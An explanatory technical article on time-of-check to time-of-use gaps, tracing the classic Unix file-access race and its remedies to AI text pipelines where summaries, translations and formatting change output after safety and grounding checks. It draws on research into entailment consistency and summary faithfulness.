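# Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Gaps in AI Output Validation

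## What is a gap between checking an output and using it?

A check-use gap is any interval or stage after a check in which the checked thing can change before anyone uses it. In computer security, the flaws that such gaps cause are called *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) flaws, and the classical cases involve files. Systems built on large language models have the same kind of gap because they often pass a text through a pipeline of stages, some of them language models, between the first draft and the reader. An early stage may check the text for safety, or for grounding, which means that the given sources support every claim in it. Later stages may shorten the text, translate it or fit it into a table. A check's verdict applies only to the exact text and context that went into the check, so if a later stage changes the text, the reader receives a version that was never checked.

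The definition of these flaws does not require an attacker, although most of the security literature on them is about attackers. In text pipelines, an ordinary mistake in a summary or translation is enough to cause the problem.

### The file-system case

Unix allows a program to run with the privileges of its owner rather than those of the person who started it. When the owner is root, the account with full control of the machine, the program can open almost any file. Sometimes it has to write to a file on the user's behalf, as a terminal program does when it saves a log of the session, and then it should write only where the user could have written without help. The system call `open()` cannot enforce that limit, since it goes by the privileges the program is running with. Unix therefore has another call, `access()`, which tests a pathname such as `/tmp/X` against the permissions of the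 person who started the program. The obvious way to write the program is to use the two in turn:

```
if access("/tmp/X") allows writing:
    f = open("/tmp/X")
    write the log to f
```

Between the two calls, another process can delete `/tmp/X` and give the same name to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file, although `access()` tested only the file that previously had that name. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) treats this as the archetype of the flaw and reports it in several versions of xterm, a common terminal program. The `access()` call dates from 1979, and *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) points out that it has had this problem from the start. Dean and Hu cite a 1974 IBM paper for the flaw's name.

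The problem arises because the operating system looks up a pathname again each time a program uses it, starting at the top of the directory tree and following each component until it reaches a file. `access()` and `open()` each do their own lookup, so they may reach different files if a name or directory changes in between. A file descriptor, the number that `open()` returns, is tied directly to the file, so later changes to names and directories don't affect which file it refers to.

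Bishop and Dilger say the flaw requires two conditions. The *programming condition* is that the program contains an interval between two operations, where the later operation relies on something the earlier one established. The *environmental condition* is that someone untrusted can upset that assumption during the interval. If only trusted users could alter the directory containing `/tmp/X`, nobody could exploit the same code. Safety therefore depends partly on where a program runs, which is one reason that reading the source code is not enough to tell whether the program is safe.

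They add that the object's name can come to point to something else, or the object's contents can change. A file descriptor protects only against the first kind of change. If another process edits the file while the program holds it open, the descriptor still leads to the right file, but its contents have changed. This second kind of change is more relevant to text pipelines.

### The standard remedies

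One remedy is to bind early, which means getting a reference to the object itself once and using that reference for every later operation. The repair can be small, as it was for a flaw that Bishop and Dilger found in sendmail 8.6.10, a mail program. Their prototype scanner reported 24 suspicious pairs of calls in the source code, and manual analysis left five that met the programming condition. In one of these, sendmail read a file's permissions by name and later set permissions by name, so the new permissions could end up on a different file. Version 8.7 fixed this with `fchmod()`, which sets an open file's permissions through its descriptor.

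Another remedy is to make the check and the use a single atomic step, which no other process can interrupt. In the example, the program can temporarily give up its special privileges and call `open()` directly. The operating system then checks the user's permission and opens the file in the same call. The Linux manual's *access(2)* page recommends this and advises programmers to avoid using `access()` for this check altogether. Dean and Hu caution that the calls for switching privileges behave differently across versions of Unix and can fail silently, which makes the remedy hard to port.

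Dean and Hu also proved that something of this sort is necessary. Suppose that a program can test permission only by pathname, that no single call both tests permission and returns a fixed handle on the file, and that an opponent can always act between any two calls. Then no sequence of calls is secure, however many redundant tests the programmer adds. The opponent can see to it that every test meets a permitted file and that every other call meets one and the same forbidden file. All the tests pass, and the program has no inconsistency to detect. The result extends beyond files, to any system in which nothing can check a thing and acquire it in one operation. (Repeated checking can still make a successful attack very unlikely, which is a weaker guarantee.)

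Where neither remedy is available, the usual advice is to check as late as possible, which narrows the gap but does not close it. *CWE-367*, the TOCTOU entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE, recommends shortening the time between check and use only as a fallback, and adds that this "will not fix the problem". *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that act on web pages after the pages have changed, draws the same lesson from the file-system work. It advises against checking a changeable name and then relying on it again, and recommends keeping any remaining check close to the operation that depends on it.

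These remedies rest on an older principle called *complete mediation*, which says that a system should check every access to every object. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 list of design principles for secure systems. They were wary of designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result becomes wrong as soon as the facts behind it change, unless the system updates it. The same is true of a stored verdict on a text.

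MITRE's most basic advice on TOCTOU is not to check before the use, because the check creates a false sense of security. This can be sensible for files, since `open()` enforces permissions itself when the program calls it with the right privileges. The analogy between files and text fails here, because nothing at the reader's end blocks a sentence that the sources do not support. If the pipeline drops its grounding check, no other mechanism will catch that sentence.

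### Races and ordering errors

The password-file example is a race, meaning that something outside the program changes the checked object, and whether harm results depends on timing. A race does not need an attacker. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, described one in its account of the October 2025 outage of its DynamoDB database service. Several independent processes, which AWS calls DNS Enactors, update the records that tell other computers where to find the service. Before an Enactor applies a plan for these records, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that one Enactor ran so slowly that its check was stale by the time it acted. It applied an old plan, which another Enactor then deleted as part of its clean-up routine. Each process did what its designers intended, but the deletion removed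 every address for the service in the affected region.

How often a race goes wrong depends heavily on the machine. Dean and Hu ran the unprotected `access()` and `open()` pair a million times on a single-processor computer under FreeBSD while a second program tried to swap the file between the two calls. The swap succeeded 14 times. On a two-processor computer, it succeeded 117,573 times in a million.

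An ordering error occurs when the program itself changes the data after validating it. MITRE's catalogue lists this as "early validation" (*CWE-179*), with two special cases below it. In one of these, *CWE-180*, a program validates its input before converting it to a standard form. For example, a program meant to accept only paths inside one directory tests whether the path begins with `/safe_dir/`. The input `/safe_dir/../` passes. The program then converts the path to standard form. Because the two dots mean "go up one directory", the result is `/`, the top of the file system.

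In the other special case, MITRE's *CWE-181*, a safety measure causes the problem. For example, a program might reject any directory name that contains two dots in a row, then remove tildes from the names it accepts, for unrelated reasons. A name with a tilde between two dots passes the check, but removing the tilde leaves two dots in a row. Removing tildes before the check would have prevented this.

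No other process touched the data in either example, and the same input gives the same bad result every time, however fast the machine is. Ordering errors and races therefore need different remedies. Locking a file helps against a race because it keeps other processes away, but it doesn't prevent a change that the program makes itself. Validating after all the changes are finished fixes an ordering error but doesn't protect against a race. MITRE's corrected code for the path example has the right order but is still open to a race. It converts the path to its standard form, tests it, and then converts the path again to return it. The conversion depends on the file system, so if a link changed between the two conversions, the returned path could still differ from the tested one.

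Most reports of early validation concern file paths, but MITRE notes that "the concept applies whenever validation occurs". It also expects these errors to become more frequent as secure programming spreads, since they usually come from badly implemented defences. Adding checks to an AI system carries the same risk, because each check creates another point in the pipeline after which the text should not change.

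### An output pipeline, stage by stage

Consider an invented but ordinary service that answers questions about medicines from published trial reports. It has seven stages.

A language model reads the trial report and drafts an answer. A guard model, trained or prompted to judge whether a text is acceptable, checks the draft for unsafe content. Another model checks grounding by comparing each claim in the draft with the report. The draft passes both checks. A further model then summarizes the answer to fit a phone screen, and the next one translates the summary into Spanish, the reader's language. A formatting stage puts the content into a table with one row for each medicine, and the service delivers the table to the reader.

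Both checks correctly approve this sentence in the draft: "The trial found no increase in bleeding at 5 mg in adults under 65; data for older adults are insufficient." The table below shows what happens to it through to the end.

| Stage | Text that leaves the stage | Checks that this exact text has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | "The trial found no increase in bleeding at 5 mg in adults under 65; data for older adults are insufficient." | None yet |
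| Safety check | The same sentence | Safety |
| Grounding check | The same sentence | Safety and grounding |
| Summary | "The trial found no increase in bleeding at 5 mg." | None |
| Translation | "El ensayo no encontró hemorragias con 5 mg." (The trial found no bleeding at 5 mg.) | None |
| Formatting | "Bleeding risk: none" (in Spanish) | None |
| Delivery | The same table cell | None |

The summary drops the age limit and the warning about older adults. It reads fluently and uses only words from the approved sentence, but it now appears to cover everyone. A 72-year-old reader would think it applies to her, although according to the approved sentence there isn't enough data to know whether it does.

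The translation misplaces the negation. In English, "no" applied to "increase", meaning that patients on the medicine bled no more often than the comparison group, though some patients in both groups may have bled. The Spanish sentence negates the bleeding, so it means that nobody bled. A correct version would have kept the word for increase ("no encontró un aumento de las hemorragias").

The formatting stage has to fill a short cell in a column for bleeding risk. It receives a sentence saying that the trial found no bleeding, so "none" is a reasonable entry. But the cell has no room for the dose or the source, and it presents what a single trial observed as a property of the medicine. The stage changed the text it received only slightly, but the cell differs greatly from the approved sentence. The trial report does not support "Bleeding risk: none" for older adults or anyone else, and a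 competent grounding check would have rejected the cell if it had received it.

By the distinction above, the summary, the translation and the formatting are all ordering errors, because the pipeline itself changes the text after the checks have run, in the sequence its designers chose. These errors require no attacker or unlucky timing, and the service could produce the same cell on an isolated machine with one user. An ordering error can even arise among the checks. If the grounding stage rewrites unsupported sentences instead of only reporting them, the safety verdict applies to the wording before the rewrite. Races are possible too. The trial's sponsor might correct the report after the grounding check and before delivery, which would change the evidence for the draft but not the draft itself. In this pipeline, though, a race occurs only if something outside it changes at the wrong moment,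 while the three later stages rewrite the text for every reader.

Language models also make these ordering errors harder to predict than the ones in MITRE's catalogue. File path conversion follows fixed rules, so a programmer can work out in advance which inputs will become dangerous. A model's summary follows no such rules, so it may keep the age limit in one run and drop it in the next, and the model may handle a hundred similar sentences well before it fails on one. The gap exists in every run but causes damage only in some, so a team that tests its pipeline on a handful of answers can easily miss it.

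The service's own records may not help either. Suppose it files its verdicts under a request number, so that answer 4127 is recorded as safe and grounded. That number referred to an English sentence with an age limit when the checks ran, but refers to a cell in a Spanish table at delivery. Like the pathname `/tmp/X`, the number stays the same when the thing it refers to changes. Anyone who looks up the record for the delivered cell will find two passes that belong to a different text.

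## When does approval of one text carry over to a text made from it?

The medicine service's two checks passed a text that the reader never saw, but their results may still be correct for the text she did see. If the last stages had changed only the font, the text would not need a new grounding check. Whether an earlier result still holds depends on which property the check tests and how the later stages can change that property.

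### Preserved properties

Write C for a check, x for the approved text, T for a transformation and y = T(x) for the delivered text. Let P be the set of all texts that have the checked property. Then T *preserves* the property if

x ∈ P implies T(x) ∈ P, for every text x.

Suppose for now that the check is perfect, so that it passes exactly the texts in P. Then "C(x) = pass" guarantees "C(y) = pass" if and only if T preserves the property. If T preserves it, a pass for x means that x is in P, so y is also in P and would pass. If T does not preserve it, T turns at least one text in P into a text outside P. The check would pass the original text and fail the transformed one.

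The words "for every text" are needed because a summary may happen to keep every condition, but only someone who reads it can know that. For the verdict to carry over, somebody has to know in advance what T can and cannot do. This is feasible for a program that changes fonts and much harder for a language model.

If two transformations each preserve a property, applying one after the other preserves it too. A pipeline made only of such stages therefore needs just one check, at the start. A stage that doesn't preserve the property breaks this guarantee anywhere in the pipeline, although a later stage may restore the property, for example by adding a missing warning. A stage can also preserve a property while making the text useless. Deleting the whole text preserves grounding, because an empty text makes no unsupported claims.

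Real checks make mistakes, so a check's verdict may not match whether a text has the property being checked. Suppose 97% of the texts that pass a grounding check are actually grounded. If T preserves grounding, at least 97% of the texts T makes from them are also grounded. But the check might reject some of those, since a guard model can change its verdict when a text is merely paraphrased.

### Grounding and entailment

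One statement entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), a study of how consistently language models answer, writes M(f) for the set of situations where f is true, so f entails g when M(f) ⊆ M(g).

On a strict reading, a text is grounded when its sources entail every claim in it. Entailment is transitive, so if the sources entail a draft and the draft entails its summary, the sources also entail the summary. Any stage that adds nothing beyond what its input entails therefore preserves grounding. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) traces this rule to the syllogism and to what proof theorists call the cut rule.

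This is convenient for a pipeline, because a later stage can compare its output with the approved draft instead of the long source documents. However, entailment by the approved text is sufficient for grounding but not necessary, so the comparison can be too strict. For example, if the formatting stage adds the trial's name from the report, the sources entail the result but the draft doesn't.

The medicine service's summary failed this test when it dropped "in adults under 65". If a trial found more bleeding in 70-year-olds but not in younger patients, the approved claim about adults under 65 would be true and the summary would be false. The approved claim therefore does not entail the summary, which is stronger in the sense that it is true in fewer situations.

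Deleting words can weaken a claim or strengthen it. "Some patients under 65 reported headaches" entails "Some patients reported headaches," but "No patients under 65 reported headaches" does not entail "No patients reported headaches." Negation reverses the direction of entailment between specific and general terms. Yanaka and colleagues give the example that "The child is not holding plants" entails "The child is not holding flowers"; without the "not", the entailment runs from flowers to plants. So a rule that a summary may only delete words does not ensure that the source supports the summary.

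Removing a verb of opinion or expectation can also change what a text claims. Yanaka and colleagues built test sentences from 15 verbs such as "know" and "notice", which imply that what follows is true, and 15 such as "hope" and "expect", which don't. "Someone expects that Tom and Ann admire Greg and Fred" does not entail that Tom admires Greg. Similarly, a summarizer that shortens "The investigators expect that the medicine reduces bleeding" to "The medicine reduces bleeding" presents an expectation as a result.

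### Why a score for "supported" is not transitive

No program can inspect every possible situation, so pipelines estimate entailment. A classifier or language model scores how well one text supports another, and the pipeline accepts any score above a threshold. Researchers call the underlying task *natural language inference* (NLI), which is deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

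Even with a perfect scorer, approval of each step does not guarantee that the sources support the summary well enough to pass. *Is This Your Final Answer?* defines the degree to which f entails g as 1 minus the probability that f is true and g is false. Whenever the sources are true and the summary is false, the draft is either false, which lowers the score for the step from sources to draft, or true, which lowers the score for the step from draft to summary. The shortfalls can therefore add up. If both steps score 0.95, the sources may support the summary only to 0.90, so with a threshold of 0.95 both steps pass but the direct comparison fails.

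The loss can be much larger if the score measures how likely g is, given f. "Pip is a penguin" makes "Pip is a bird" certain, and "Pip is a bird" makes "Pip can fly" likely, but a penguin can't fly. Trained classifiers are even further from entailment, since most estimate how a human annotator would label the pair.

Classifiers also make plain errors, and one wrong judgment is enough to invalidate a series that depends on it. In an example from *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), the premise is "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing." Human judges rejected the conclusion that the girl steals, but a language model labelled it as fact and an NLI classifier judged it entailed. A grounding check with this weakness would let a pipeline report a patient's complaint about a medicine as an established side effect.

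Several groups have tested whether a model's verdicts are consistent with one another. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) wrote rules for what transitivity requires of the three NLI labels and applied them to 100,000 triples of image captions. Classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, broke the rules in about 15% of the triples where one applied. Extra training with a penalty for violations nearly eliminated them. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, though, since a classifier that answered "entailed" to everything would never break a rule.

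Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, ran a test that closely resembles a pipeline. They split each hypothesis into small claims and kept those that the model judged the hypothesis to entail. If the model also judged that the premise entails the hypothesis, it should accept every one of those claims when it compares them directly with the premise. Six language models did so in 70.4% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 88.9% (GPT-4o) of such cases. If we treat the premise as a source and the hypothesis as an answer, then in the remaining cases the model approved the answer against the source and the claims against the answer, but rejected at least one claim against the source.

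Those six models are old now, but *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026) reports that current pre-trained models still do poorly on tests of negation, mutual exclusivity and consistency, and that larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones. These models had not yet had the additional training that turns them into assistants or guard models, so the results are only indirect evidence about the checks in a working pipeline.

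A model can misjudge whether one text follows from another even when the two are identical. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on 180 pairs in which the premise and the hypothesis were the same, and one model failed to label one of the pairs as an entailment. Its output gave the reason that the two statements conveyed the same information, so there was no inference between them.

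### Warnings, banned strings and joined texts

Many checks concern what a text contains rather than what its sources support. A text that passes a check for a required warning will still pass whatever is added at the end, but it may fail if something is deleted. A summarizer that drops only the warning produces a text that its source fully supports but that fails the check.

Deleting parts of a text that contains no banned string can create one, unless what remains is a single unbroken excerpt. Suppose a medicine service bans the word "guaranteed", and a draft copied from a PDF has "guaran-" at the end of one line and "teed" at the start of the next. The draft passes the check, but a formatting stage then removes the hyphen and the line break, creating the banned word. MITRE's *CWE-182* covers this kind of error, which also produced the two adjacent dots in the earlier example of directory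 names.

Decoding has the same effect without removing anything. Web pages often write the less-than sign as `&lt;`, so a dose "below 5 mg" may appear as `&lt;5 mg`. This text passes a check for angle brackets, but decoding it later produces one. The remedy is again to validate after decoding. MITRE adds that a program should never decode the same input twice, because the second decoding can bring back a character the check had ruled out.

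Joining two texts is a risk when each contains part of the banned string. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) gives an exact example involving a different property, normalization. Unicode can represent "â" as one character or as an "a" followed by a separate circumflex, and each normalization form chooses one standard spelling. A text containing only "a" is normalized, and so is one containing only the circumflex. Joined in that order, they form the two-character spelling, which Normalization Form C does not allow. However, any excerpt from a normalized text is also normalized.

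A team that knows exactly how a stage can break a property can sometimes re-check only the part of the text where that can happen. The Unicode Consortium notes that after joining two normalized strings, a program can restore normalization by normalizing only the characters around the boundary. Similarly, if neither text contains a banned string of m characters, any occurrence in the joined text must cross the boundary, so a program only needs to search the last m − 1 characters of the first text together with the first m − 1 characters of the second.

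In the table below, "yes" means that the transformation preserves the property for every text, and "no" means that some texts lose it.

| Property | Cutting words out | Taking one unbroken excerpt | Joining two approved texts | Decoding characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources support every claim | No: the cut may remove a condition | No: the excerpt may omit a condition | Yes, if every sentence keeps its meaning | Yes, if the meaning stays the same |
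| Contains the required warning | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the warning's own characters stay the same |
| Contains no banned string | No: the remaining pieces may form it | Yes | No: it may form across the boundary | No |
| Is in a Unicode normalization form | No | Yes | No | No |

The table has no column for summarizing or translating with a language model because every entry would be "no". Nothing in the way such a model works limits what it can write. It may preserve a property almost every time, but only measurement can show how often it does.

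### Spera's result on combining safe parts

Joining texts can also break a property even when no string forms across the boundary, because a reader can combine facts from both sides. A theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes this situation, although the paper is about AI agents and tools. *Safety is Non-Compositional* models a system as a set of *capabilities*, such as searching for flights or retrieving a user's profile. A rule gives a system capability v if it has every capability in a set S. The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains A and everything the rules let a system reach from it. A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability.

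The theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule, by which u₁ and u₂ together give f. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ can't apply the rule, but a system with both reaches f. If every rule needed just one capability, this could not happen, because anything reachable from the union would already be reachable from one of the two sets.

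Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is familiar in logic and computer security, and presents the contribution as a precise version of it for AI agents. To show that joint requirements are common, Spera examines 900 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and finds at least one such requirement in 42.6% of them. That is evidence about how tasks are built, and none of those runs was a safety incident. Another theorem in the paper, that each added capability brings diminishing returns, is wrong. In the three-capability example, u₂ adds one capability to an empty set but two to a set that already contains u₁. The result on unions doesn't depend on that theorem.

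Spera defines capabilities as functional abilities, such as speech recognition or database queries, but the mathematics can also apply to sentences in a document. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), a follow-up paper, represents each capability as a true-or-false statement and each rule as an "if these, then that" inference. Those statements can be sentences. Suppose a hospital forbids publishing a named person's diagnosis. One approved passage states that the patient in bed 4 has cancer, and another states that the mayor is in bed 4. Each passage follows the rule on its own, but a document that contains both reveals the mayor's diagnosis.

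*Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets US officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association that meets the standards for classification. It also requires people who summarize or extract classified information to carry its markings forward to the new document. A new text therefore inherits its sources' restrictions by default, but it can also be restricted when its sources were not.

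Spera's model does not fit a stage that rewrites a single text. In the model, every subset of a safe set is safe, because the rules respond only to what is present. But "The usual dose is 5 mg" may be safe to publish with "Do not take this medicine with warfarin" and unsafe without it. The model also has no operation that replaces a statement with a stronger one, as happened when the summary lost its age limit. The theorem is therefore a good reason to check a document that a pipeline assembles from separately approved passages, but it does not support claims about summaries or translations of one approved text. For those claims, the definition of a preserved property is enough.

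### The arithmetic of chains

When a stage preserves a property most of the time, the question becomes how quickly the failures add up. The simplest model assumes that each of k stages preserves the property with probability p, independently of the others. The property then survives every stage with probability p^k. Five stages at 0.98 give 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, and five at 0.95 give 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so a pipeline can lose the property in almost a quarter of its texts although no single stage fails more than one time in twenty. (Experiments with repeated editing, described later, test this model against measured decay.)

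Independence is a strong assumption, because some sentences are hard to process correctly at every stage. In an extreme case, the same 2% of texts go wrong at all five stages and the other 98% never do. Each stage still has p = 0.98, but 98% of the texts survive, rather than the roughly 90% expected under independence. If no two stages damage the same text, the losses add up to 10%. Survival therefore lies between 90% and 98%, and the independent model's estimate is close to the bottom of that range. If each stage damages 5% of the texts, the range is 75% to 95%.

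Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. In Srikanth and Rudinger's tests, Llama-3-70B's verdicts were consistent on 89.5% of the examples it had labelled correctly but only 46.3% of those it had labelled wrongly. These are errors of judgement rather than rewriting, but stages that use the same model are likely to share weaknesses in both.

The model can also be too optimistic, because teams usually measure each stage on clean inputs. A translator that does well on full sentences may do worse on the clipped output of a summarizer. The exact probability that a text keeps the property through every stage is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each factor is the probability that a stage preserves the property given that all earlier stages did. This doesn't assume that the stages are independent, but a team can measure the factors only by running the stages together. Even then, the product excludes texts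 that lost the property and regained it through a later repair.

Whether p refers to a sentence or a whole answer also matters. Suppose each stage preserves grounding in 98% of sentences, and a ten-sentence answer is grounded only if every sentence is. Assuming independence as before, about 82% of answers are fully grounded after one stage, and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, after five.

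## What changes when approved text is summarized?

Calculating how often a property survives a chain of stages requires knowing how often each stage preserves it. For a summarizer, that rate depends on which errors are counted. A summary can contradict the approved text, make a claim the text does not support, or merely leave something out. The table gives invented examples of five common changes.

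| Change | Approved text | Summary | Relation to the approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost qualifier | "The cream cleared mild eczema in most patients." | "The cream cleared eczema in most patients." | Goes beyond it |
| Past result turned into a general claim | "In this trial, the tablets shortened colds by a day." | "The tablets shorten colds by a day." | Goes beyond it |
| Two claims merged | "The low dose reduced pain, and the high dose reduced swelling." | "The high dose reduced pain and swelling." | Goes beyond it |
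| Quotation given to the wrong speaker | "The manufacturer called the result a 'breakthrough', but the doctor who led the trial declined to comment." | "The doctor who led the trial called the result a 'breakthrough'." | Contradicts it |
| Omitted warning | "Take one tablet a day, and do not drink alcohol." | "Take one tablet a day." | Only omits something |

Dropping a qualifier broadens a claim, as when the medicine service's summary left out the age limit. Changing "shortened" to "shorten" can do the same, because it turns a result about the people in one trial into a claim about anyone who takes the tablets. Merging can happen when a summarizer combines two statements in one sentence and attaches a detail of one to the subject of the other. Every word of the merged example comes from the approved sentence, so a check for unfamiliar names or numbers would not catch the error. The quotation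 example contradicts the approved text only because that text mentions that the doctor declined to comment. Without that detail, the summary would go beyond the text rather than contradict it.

A check for contradictions alone would catch the misplaced quotation but miss the other four changes. Requiring the approved text to entail the summary should catch the first four changes, but it would not catch the missing alcohol warning. Catching that omission requires a check that accounts for which parts of the original the reader needs.

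### Overgeneralized research findings

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured the first two changes in summaries of published research. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The originals, from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, are a fair stand-in for approved text because their authors and editors had already decided how broadly to state each claim.

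Two experts coded every original and every summary. They marked a text as "generalized" if its results included at least one of three things:

- a statement about a whole category with no number or quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the present tense;
- a recommendation to act.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them independently. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement.

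For six of the models, Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with one that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many texts out of 100 had a generalized conclusion when the models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts.

| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | (same abstracts) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
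| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstract summaries, it raised the odds of one by a factor of 1.90. The statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.025), and nobody has established the cause. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the effect may resemble what happens when people are told not to think of a pink elephant and then think of one. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, worked better. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

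The comparison with human writers used 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of generalizing. Odds are the number of summaries that generalize divided by the number that don't, so the difference in percentages is smaller than 4.85 times. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalized, for example, about 68% of the models' would have. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalized more often.

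These counts measure the form of a conclusion, and some of the changes are slight. For example, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept both the restriction to adults with obesity and the comparison with patients who had no surgery. A reasonable grounding check might pass that sentence, but it should reject LLaMA 3.3's summary of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The researchers had concluded that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", which drops the doses and the time limit and adds a claim about safety. The share of summaries that would fail a grounding check is therefore probably lower than the table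 suggests, but the study's data don't show by how much.

Some qualifiers are already missing from a paper's abstract before a model summarizes it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used one language model to judge how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract and in the discussion section. In some fields, the model usually rated the abstract's statement as stronger. A pipeline that checks an answer against an abstract can therefore approve a claim that is more certain than the full paper supports, and the summarizer may then overstate it further. The test covered only a few journals from a single publisher.

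### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Summaries have become more faithful over the years. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) recounts the first large study of hallucination in summaries, in which Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that more than 30% of generated summaries contained content the source did not support. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which describes an automated judge of faithfulness, lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B.

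Newer models still make such errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The material ranged from Chinese novels to European Union law. Annotators, who did not know which summaries were human, rated the human ones more faithful than those of all five models. They rated the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent than the human ones, so readers can't take coherence as a sign of accuracy.

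Liu and colleagues also asked each model to write an abstract of the group's paper without making claims beyond the text. The five abstracts contained eight errors, with at least one in each. GPT wrote that Claude came closest to the human summaries, but according to the paper, GPT did. Claude counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven, and Gemini misnamed a fact-checking method. Most of these errors contradict the paper, unlike the broadened claims that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. Because the test used only one document, chosen as an illustration, it shows what kinds of error occur but not how often.

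*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (May 2026) checked the generated answers that Google shows with its search results. Of 98,020 claims in these answers, 88.97% were consistent with the pages they cited. The remaining 11% overstates the problem because the researchers did not collect some of the cited pages, mainly ones written by a site's users. If those pages supported every claim in doubt, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The failures were unevenly spread, with fewer than half the claims supported in 2.74% of the answers.

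These figures cover additions and distortions, but in medicine, omissions appear to be more common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. An older evaluation of GPT-4 found a smaller gap, with omissions in 47% of its emergency-department summaries and hallucinations in 42%.

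Lin and colleagues explain that omissions are harder to detect because a checker has no fixed list of claims to verify and must first decide what belonged in the summary. Their tool learns this from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. It ranks the sentences in a new patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to include them, then uses a language model to find which of the top 100 the summary doesn't cover. They tested it on Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays, and two doctors reviewed up to ten suspected omissions for each. On average, 5.6 per summary were confirmed by at least one doctor as clinically meaningful. The true number could be higher, since the doctors saw only the ten highest-ranked candidates.

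A model can therefore add nothing false and still leave out a lot. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without hallucination or distortion, but both omitted information. The balance between omissions and additions differs by task. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. One possible reason is that explaining a trial to a patient leads a model to add background that the trial record does not contain.

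None of these figures can be used directly as p in the formula for chains. Some are rates per claim and others are rates per summary. Most also come from comparing summaries with long source documents, whereas a pipeline may be summarizing a short answer that has already passed a check. A short answer contains less to misread, but each of its qualifiers is more likely to be needed.

### Two cases from the news

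In December 2024, Apple introduced AI notification summaries to British iPhone users. The BBC edited and published its stories as usual, and its app sent alerts about them. Apple's software then condensed groups of alerts into single notifications. According to the BBC, one notification began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was in custody on a charge of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The same notification summarized two other stories accurately.

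The previous month, a ProPublica journalist had pointed out a similar summary, "Netanyahu arrested", of a *New York Times* alert. The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The summary thus presented an arrest that might never happen as one that already had. The BBC could not verify the journalist's screenshot of the summary.

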